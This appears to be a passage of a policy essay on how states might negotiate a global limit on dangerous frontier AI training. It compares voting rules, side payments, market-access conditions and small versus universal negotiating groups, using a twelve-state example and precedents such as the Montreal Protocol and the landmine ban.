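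The problem gets worse if negotiators cover both subjects with one rule. Suppose the first government's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the rule and each of its two preferences. If it cares equally about safety and access, it will choose a strictness of 45. If it cares twice as much about access, it will choose (80 + 2 × 10) / 3, or about 33. In the twelve-state example, it would then seem to want a looser limit than developer state B, which prefers 40, even though it wants catastrophic capabilities restricted twice as strictly as B does.

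States without frontier AI may want both access to AI and strict limits on dangerous models, and for most uses these wishes do not conflict. A school that needs a tutor in Swahili, or a clinic that needs help with its records, does not need a model that can design a pathogen. The wishes conflict when the same capability is both useful and dangerous. Hacking is the clearest case, because a model that finds unknown flaws in a bank's software can help either the bank or a thief. A country with no computer emergency response team has the most to gain from automated defence and may also be the easiest to attack. If a treaty stopped developers from building such models, it would protect that country from attacks that use them but also prevent it from using them for defence.

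Access to computing power conflicts with a limit on training runs only at a fairly large scale. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 2,900 chips would take about 100 days to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold that the Centre for Future Generations proposed. A regional pool with a few hundred chips could run existing models and train small ones without coming near that threshold. A pool with several thousand might cross it, and the countries sharing it would then have reason to want a looser limit.

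Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are often the cheapest way for a poor country to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign company. But nobody can recall a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. A treaty might allow a company to operate a model under supervision while forbidding it to publish the weights. That would be a moderate restriction for the developer but a severe one for a country that relied on open models.

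Latecomers may also object to the level of the limit. If it is just above what American and Chinese companies have already built, those companies keep their lead and nobody else can overtake them. If it is lower, those companies have to withdraw products they already sell. A government that hopes to build its own frontier models may therefore see a strict limit as a way to preserve the leaders' advantage, even if it accepts that the danger is real.

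Nuclear technology raised similar problems. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but kept the right to civilian nuclear energy. The IAEA promotes civilian uses and checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. The bargain has worked worst for uranium enrichment, which produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for a bomb. Governments have argued for decades about how much enrichment Iran may do. An AI agreement would probably lead to similar disputes over models just below the threshold. Unlike the nuclear treaty's ban, which fell mainly on states that had no nuclear weapons, an AI limit would first restrict the states that already lead.

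### Who has named a threshold?

Very few governments have stated where a catastrophic threshold should fall. Neither the Seoul statement nor the September call defined its threshold, and the hosts in Barbados did not propose one.

States without frontier AI have come closest to an official position in their domestic laws. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI law applies safety duties at a looser threshold of 10^26 operations. Both thresholds are based on computing power instead of dangerous capabilities, and neither law requires a developer to stop when a model crosses the threshold. The laws show that some states without the leading companies will set a threshold, but not which threshold they would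 accept for a global ban.

Most other governments may not have decided. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung. Their diplomats have had a few months to form a view on a question that many experts find hard. In the twelve-state example, eight of the ten non-developers already want a strictness of 50 or more when they join the talks. But an incident like the one in Australia might persuade real governments that are still undecided to support a tight limit, while an offer of chips or investment from a developer state might persuade them to accept a loose one.

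## Which procedures would let stricter preferences count?

Majority voting would give strict governments more influence, but it could drive away the states whose companies the treaty is meant to restrain. In the twelve-state example, developers A and B prefer strictness levels of 20 and 40, and the ten non-developers prefer 10, 30, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 80 and 90. Suppose each state votes against any limit stricter than the one it prefers. A limit of 50 then gets eight votes, enough for a simple or two-thirds majority. Any stricter limit gets at most six votes, one short of a simple majority.

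| Votes needed, out of 12 | Strictest limit that can pass |
|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 50 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 11 | 20 |
| 12 (consensus) | 10 |

After losing the vote, A and B can refuse to join, and so can the states that prefer 10 and 30. The limit of 50 would then apply only to the other eight states, none of which has a frontier developer. The consensus limit of 10 covers every company but hardly restrains any of them. Even so, it may do more to limit frontier AI than the stricter treaty would.

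The middle of the table looks more promising. If eleven votes are enough, the limit is 20. Both developers accept that limit, and the vote overrules only one non-developer state. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which normally works by consensus, adopted a "consensus minus one" rule in 1992 and used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia. But the rule covered only gross violations of members' commitments, and the members had to adopt it by consensus. States that expect to lose votes seldom give up their veto, so governments that want strict rules have usually tried other methods.

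### Taking the treaty elsewhere

States that want stricter limits can leave the consensus body and write a treaty among themselves. Governments did this for landmines after the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in May 1996 to restrict mines but not ban them. The same convention has since struggled with autonomous weapons. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for mines in Korea and a delay of several years, and it gave up on the treaty when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

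Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, although American forces have hardly used such mines since the 1991 Gulf War. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to withdraw because Russia had stayed out.

Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions after CCW talks stalled in 2006, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. In 2011 the United States proposed a looser CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states refused to accept it because they already had a stricter treaty. The United States had not joined the ban, but Textron, its last manufacturer of the weapons, stopped making them in 2016 after orders fell and investors came under pressure to avoid such companies.

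In 2017, the states that wanted a complete ban on nuclear weapons got one, by a United Nations vote of 122 to one. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Nearly all the states that supported the ban had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so it changed little about the weapons they held.

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty negotiated by consensus until March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Within a week they took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. This worked because the objectors were few and the largest arms exporter, the United States, voted in favour. But the negotiators had already weakened the text to satisfy large exporters, for example by applying fewer of its rules to ammunition than to weapons. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019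 President Trump repudiated the signature.

An AI treaty could use the arms-trade route if the United States and China both accepted a text and a third state, such as Russia, blocked it. In the twelve-state example, moving the text to another forum would remove the veto of the state that prefers 10 and raise the limit to 20. The landmine route would produce the limit of 50 without A and B. A mine ban still helps people in member states, because their fields contain fewer mines. A ban on dangerous training among states that do no such training protects them much less. It would have to work mainly through embarrassment, which may have worked on Textron, but a leading AI model is worth far more than a declining line of bombs.

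### Majority votes on technical limits

The Montreal Protocol lets members change the treaty's numerical limits and deadlines by a majority vote that binds every member. The 1987 text required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, by the end of the century. In 1990 the members decided to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Such a change, called an adjustment, takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

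The parties to the Montreal Protocol must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. So far they have made all adjustments by consensus, but the voting rule probably still helped, because an isolated objector knew that the others could go ahead without it.

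If an AI treaty copied this rule, with developers and non-developers as the two groups, any limit would need the support of both developers, A and B, since one out of two is not a majority. The twelve states could then adopt a limit of 20 but nothing stricter. This would disappoint the eight that want at least 50, but the limit would be double the consensus result and cover every state that stays in the treaty. A reluctant non-developer state would lose its veto, while the developers would keep theirs because they would otherwise be unlikely to sign.

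An adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's would also help with the revision problem described earlier, because members could lower an outdated compute threshold without a new treaty or the consent of every state. They would still have to agree on what adjustments could cover. Under the Protocol, the parties can bring forward a deadline for a listed chemical by adjustment, but adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty might similarly let a majority lower a threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 operations but require ratification for a new red line.

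The Montreal Protocol's success also depended on companies developing substitutes for CFCs, which made each cut easier to accept. An AI developer barred from training a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

### A bloc that holds together

The non-developer states could instead keep the consensus rule and make a veto embarrassing. Developing countries did this over hazardous waste. The Basel Convention of 1989 let rich countries send toxic waste to poorer ones that consented in writing, though many African governments had wanted a ban. By the parties' meeting in March 1994, the Group of 77 had united behind a ban, with support from China, the Nordic countries and campaigners who had tracked the shipments.

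Several industrial countries, including Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, wanted to keep trading waste for recycling, which made up much of the waste trade. The Group of 77 refused to exempt recycling from a ban on waste exports. The ban's opponents were isolated and would very probably have lost a vote, so they let it pass by consensus. The ban covered exports from members of the OECD, the organisation of mainly rich economies, to all other countries.

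That decision took another 25 years to become binding law. The parties adopted an amendment in 1995, then argued until 2011 about how many ratifications it needed, and it came into force in December 2019. By then Canada, Japan and Australia hadn't ratified it, and the United States had never joined the convention. The ban had its largest early effect through the European Union, which wrote it into its own law in the 1990s.

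Basel is the most encouraging case for non-developer states, because exporters negotiating under consensus accepted a rule that many of them had opposed. But the importing countries wanted the same thing, and each could turn away a ship by itself if the talks failed. On AI, the November vote on the Russian draft suggests that developing countries agree more about access than about limits. A government's power to turn away AI products also would not protect it from an attack by an AI agent running on servers abroad. And if an AI limit took 25 years to become binding, the systems it was written for would be obsolete by then.

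### Two rivals first

In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had failed for years to negotiate a complete ban, mainly because they could not agree on how to inspect underground tests, so they left those out. More than a hundred states signed within a few months. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

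This is sequential construction, but the founders are the most powerful states rather than the keenest. In the twelve-state example, A and B would agree on 20 and the others would join later. The state that prefers 10 could not loosen the limit, for the reason given in the section on consensus, but the states that want 50 might not be able to tighten it either.

The test-ban treaty had this problem, because an amendment needed a majority of the parties, including all three founders. In 1991 a large group of non-nuclear states tried to amend the treaty to ban underground tests as well. The amendment could not pass because two of the founders, the United States and the United Kingdom, opposed it. States that joined after the founders had widened the treaty's support without gaining any power to tighten it. States that join an AI treaty later should therefore examine its amendment clause at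 least as closely as its first threshold.

A small group could also consist of the strictest states, as with landmines. The eight that prefer 50 or more could agree on a limit of 50 at once and then try to attract the rest, but they would need to offer an incentive to join.

### Different duties and side payments

A treaty can give reluctant states different obligations or different benefits. The Montreal Protocol did both. Developing countries got ten more years to phase out CFCs, and from 1990 rich countries paid into a fund that covered the extra cost. India and China, which had stayed out at first, joined after the parties agreed on the fund. Rich countries have since paid several billion dollars into it.

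Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, explain that a founder making a single offer to every state must make it generous enough for the most reluctant one. The other members then receive more than they needed to join, an excess Thompson and Verdier call the member surplus. Separate bilateral deals avoid this excess, but each one takes time to negotiate and enforce. Founders may therefore offer most states the same contract, add special deals for the more reluctant ones and leave out the few that would require the largest concessions. Their example is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which combines a treaty for all states with American security guarantees to particular states.

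Suppose the eight states that already accept 50 want the other four to join. For simplicity, assume each reluctant state wants one point of benefit for each point by which the limit exceeds its preference.

| State | Preferred strictness | Benefit needed to accept 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant non-developer | 10 | 40 |
| Developer A | 20 | 30 |
| Other non-developer | 30 | 20 |
| Developer B | 40 | 10 |
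| Total | | 100 |

Tailored deals would require 100 points of benefits in all. If the treaty had to offer all twelve members the same benefit, each would get 40, for a total of 480, of which 380 would be surplus for the members. The state that prefers 10 is the obvious one to leave out, since it needs the largest benefit and trains no frontier models. Without it, the tailored total falls to 60. Leaving out A as well would reduce the total by another 30, but the treaty would then miss one of the two states it most needs to cover.

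Paying states for reluctance gives them a reason to exaggerate it. A would gain by claiming to prefer 10, and B might complain that it gets less than A because it was more cooperative. Thompson and Verdier cite earlier findings that countries delay bargaining to conceal what they would accept, and that treating all members alike avoids this. Similarly, in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, a common commitment did better than a tailored package.

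### Conditions on market access

Strict states can also deny a benefit to countries that stay out of an agreement. The Montreal Protocol required members to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join lost customers and suppliers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system, in which an international body would certify countries whose oversight of AI met common standards. Members would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

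In Barbados, Macron took up part of this idea by proposing to tie market access to the Paris Call. The Paris Call itself contains no such condition. In the text published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut their models down, even during training and internal use. Signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The text sets no capability threshold, so the strictness of that promise depends on each government's rules. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties either, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

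The Dutch government lists nine states, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies as having signed on 9 November. Other counts differ, probably because the text stayed open to new signatories. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion but that the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

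OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, however. A company can therefore accept a rule that its government has not. This gives market access an advantage over a treaty, because a market-access condition can apply to the company directly. The advantage is limited because a company must also obey its own government. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company took them offline, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). If Washington told American developers not to accept a foreign safety condition, they would probably have to comply.

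Any French condition on market access would depend heavily on the European Union, which sets common rules for its market. Al Bayan noted that the list of participants in the Paris meeting included no official EU representatives. Macron seems to be planning to use European law anyway. In an interview published around the time of the meeting, he said that companies would accept an audit and certification of their models before children could use them. He wants to get a European regulation and then persuade the Americans, Canadians and others to copy it, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). Children's safety is much easier to start with than a limit on training, because the harm comes from the product a company sells in Europe. A certificate for a chatbot would not reveal a more dangerous model the same company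 used only internally.

The EU has tried before to use access to its market to put pressure on reluctant great powers, with poor results. In 2012 it began to charge airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe, including the part of each flight outside European airspace. China told its airlines not to pay, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to bar American airlines from taking part. Before the end of the year, the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights from outside Europe. Governments later agreed on a global scheme that lets airlines offset much of the growth in their emissions instead of cutting them. European pressure may have hastened that agreement, but the EU had to give up most of its rule to get it.

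### Getting all twelve states to 50

With enough pressure and compensation, the twelve states could get the stricter limit of a majority vote and the full participation of consensus. If market access and side payments lead the four states that prefer a limit below 50 to accept 50, all twelve join at that limit. The four need not change their preferred limits. A would still prefer 20, but it would now rather join at 50 than stay outside.

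| Procedure | Limit | Frontier developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus among all twelve | 10 | A and B |
| Majority vote, then A and B stay out | 50 | None |
| Majority of developers and of non-developers | 20 | A and B |
| A and B first, others later | 20 | A and B |
| Majority vote with market access and side payments | 50 | A and B |

A is the hardest case that matters, because it needs a benefit of 30 points. If A would lose 25 points by losing access to the eight strict states' markets, the others have to offer it only 5 points in side payments. But if A also expects B to stay out and gain a lead worth 20 points to B at A's expense, the side payment has to rise to 25. Offering both developers a treaty that binds each of them only if the other joins therefore requires smaller side payments.

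A clause can make the treaty take effect only after both developers have ratified it. This reduces the compensation needed, because a state that refuses can no longer benefit from the others' restraint. If refusal would leave the world with no limit at all, the reversion-point calculation applies again. B and the state that prefers 30 would accept 50 without payment. A would need 10 points and the state that prefers 10 would need 30, so the total falls from 100 to 40. But the clause also gives each developer a veto again. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Several of them, including the United States and China, still have not.

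Excluding developers from strict states' markets would work only if the developers depended heavily on customers there. American companies sell AI in Europe and much of Asia, so exclusion would hurt them, but Chinese developers would still have a huge domestic market. A government that wants a more capable model for its armed forces may also accept the loss of foreign sales, and exclusion would not discourage developers from building a model they never intended to sell.

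The strict states would also have to stay united. A ban on the best models would deprive their own companies and hospitals of them, and a developer state could tempt individual governments with exemptions. Such offers are plausible. After the American order to Anthropic, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron was then asking for access to American AI, though he would later propose conditions on companies' access to markets. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment. If he is right, each cut-off makes customers more willing to look elsewhere and their threat to stop buying more credible.

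They would also need to enforce the exclusion. This would be harder for AI models than for refrigerators, which customs officers can stop at the border, because users can reach a foreign model through a disguised internet connection or download one whose weights are open. Blocking sales to large companies and public bodies would be easier, and most of the revenue may come from them, so even a ban that some users evade could deprive foreign developers of significant revenue.

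Chips look like a stronger source of pressure, because very few companies supply the best ones. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the American company Nvidia designs many. A supplier can stop a delivery much more easily than a government can block a website. But the strict states do not control this supply chain alone. Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026) reports that Macron conceded in December 2026 that Europe depends on Taiwan and the United States and can hardly advance without TSMC and Nvidia.

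The pressure would also affect the two developers differently. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold machines and chips from American companies, but both rely on the United States for their security, so the threat is hardly credible. China already faces export controls on advanced chips, so suppliers cannot threaten to cut off those sales, but they could offer to resume them if China accepted the limit. China would then use some of those chips to develop AI, so the offer makes sense only if inspectors can check how the chips are used.

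The non-developers that prefer 10 and 30 would probably be easier to win over. They might accept a strict limit on frontier training in return for computing power, training for officials, or reliable access to models below the limit. In the study by Bernauer and colleagues, treaties that offered assistance to developing countries had far more ratifications. The developers could provide much of that help at little cost, but someone would have to persuade them first.

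### A small group or a universal body?

People who favour a small group point out that only a few states can train the most capable models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of extinction from AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of training runs and verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how they are used. This limit would be much tighter than any that governments have discussed, so a treaty that starts with a small group need not be weak. But Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist.

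Two rivals may also find inspection easier to negotiate between themselves. The United States might let Chinese inspectors check one of its data centres in return for the same right in China. It has little reason to show the detailed results to 191 other governments, any of which could leak them.

Supporters of universal participation reply that states excluded from the talks would have to live with whatever the two developers chose. If A and B negotiate alone, neither wants more than 40. The two might agree to protect their lead over everyone else and call it safety, as some developing countries already suspect. A state with no say in the rules may also see little wrong with ignoring them. For these reasons, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues for giving every nation a voice in setting global standards through the UN.

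Supporters of small-group talks reply that other states can have a voice without a veto. The developers could publish drafts, hear objections and let others join later, and still decide between themselves. Chatham House concedes that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. But a voice without a vote may achieve very little, as the states that tried to extend the test ban in 1991 found.

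Governments also disagree about which small group they mean. After the G7 summit in June 2026, Macron said that "a few democracies" would build a platform to define common standards, according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. Among other things, he wanted to keep advanced models away from authoritarian regimes. At the same summit, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said the G7 should produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, KSAT reported. That would put China in third place. A club with this aim gives China a reason to speed up, whereas the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would need China as a founder. Arguments that a small group can act quickly and secretly apply to either group, but only the coalition would restrain both main developers.

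The strongest practical case for universal participation is that AI development can move to another country. If the United States and China adopted a strict limit, a company or its engineers could rent a data centre in any state outside the treaty with cheap electricity and a tolerant government. Universal membership would at least make each government responsible for AI development on its territory.

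Supporters of a small group answer that the data centre would need chips, which members could refuse to sell to outsiders. That would be a serious obstacle today, since the training run of 10^25 operations described earlier needs about 2,900 chips. If developers learned to get the same capability from a tenth of the operations, they would need only 290 chips, which a smuggler or an undeclared data centre could supply much more easily. The small group would then need other states to report chip sales, admit inspectors and close illegal projects, and states that had helped write the rules would probably be more willing to do so.

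Chatham House suggests a compromise in which smaller coalitions work inside the UN's universal forum. At the July Dialogue, Costa Rica proposed starting with shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports by 2027. These would make it easier to extend a limit from two states to many, because governments would already describe incidents in the same way, but they would not themselves limit any model. Chatham House warns that badly handled coalitions could fragment the rules further, which is a real danger when the United States and China are each recruiting partners.

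The United Kingdom plans to put AI near the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027, Libnanews reported. The G20 includes both developer states and is a tenth the size of the UN, but it also works by consensus, and Russia is a member.
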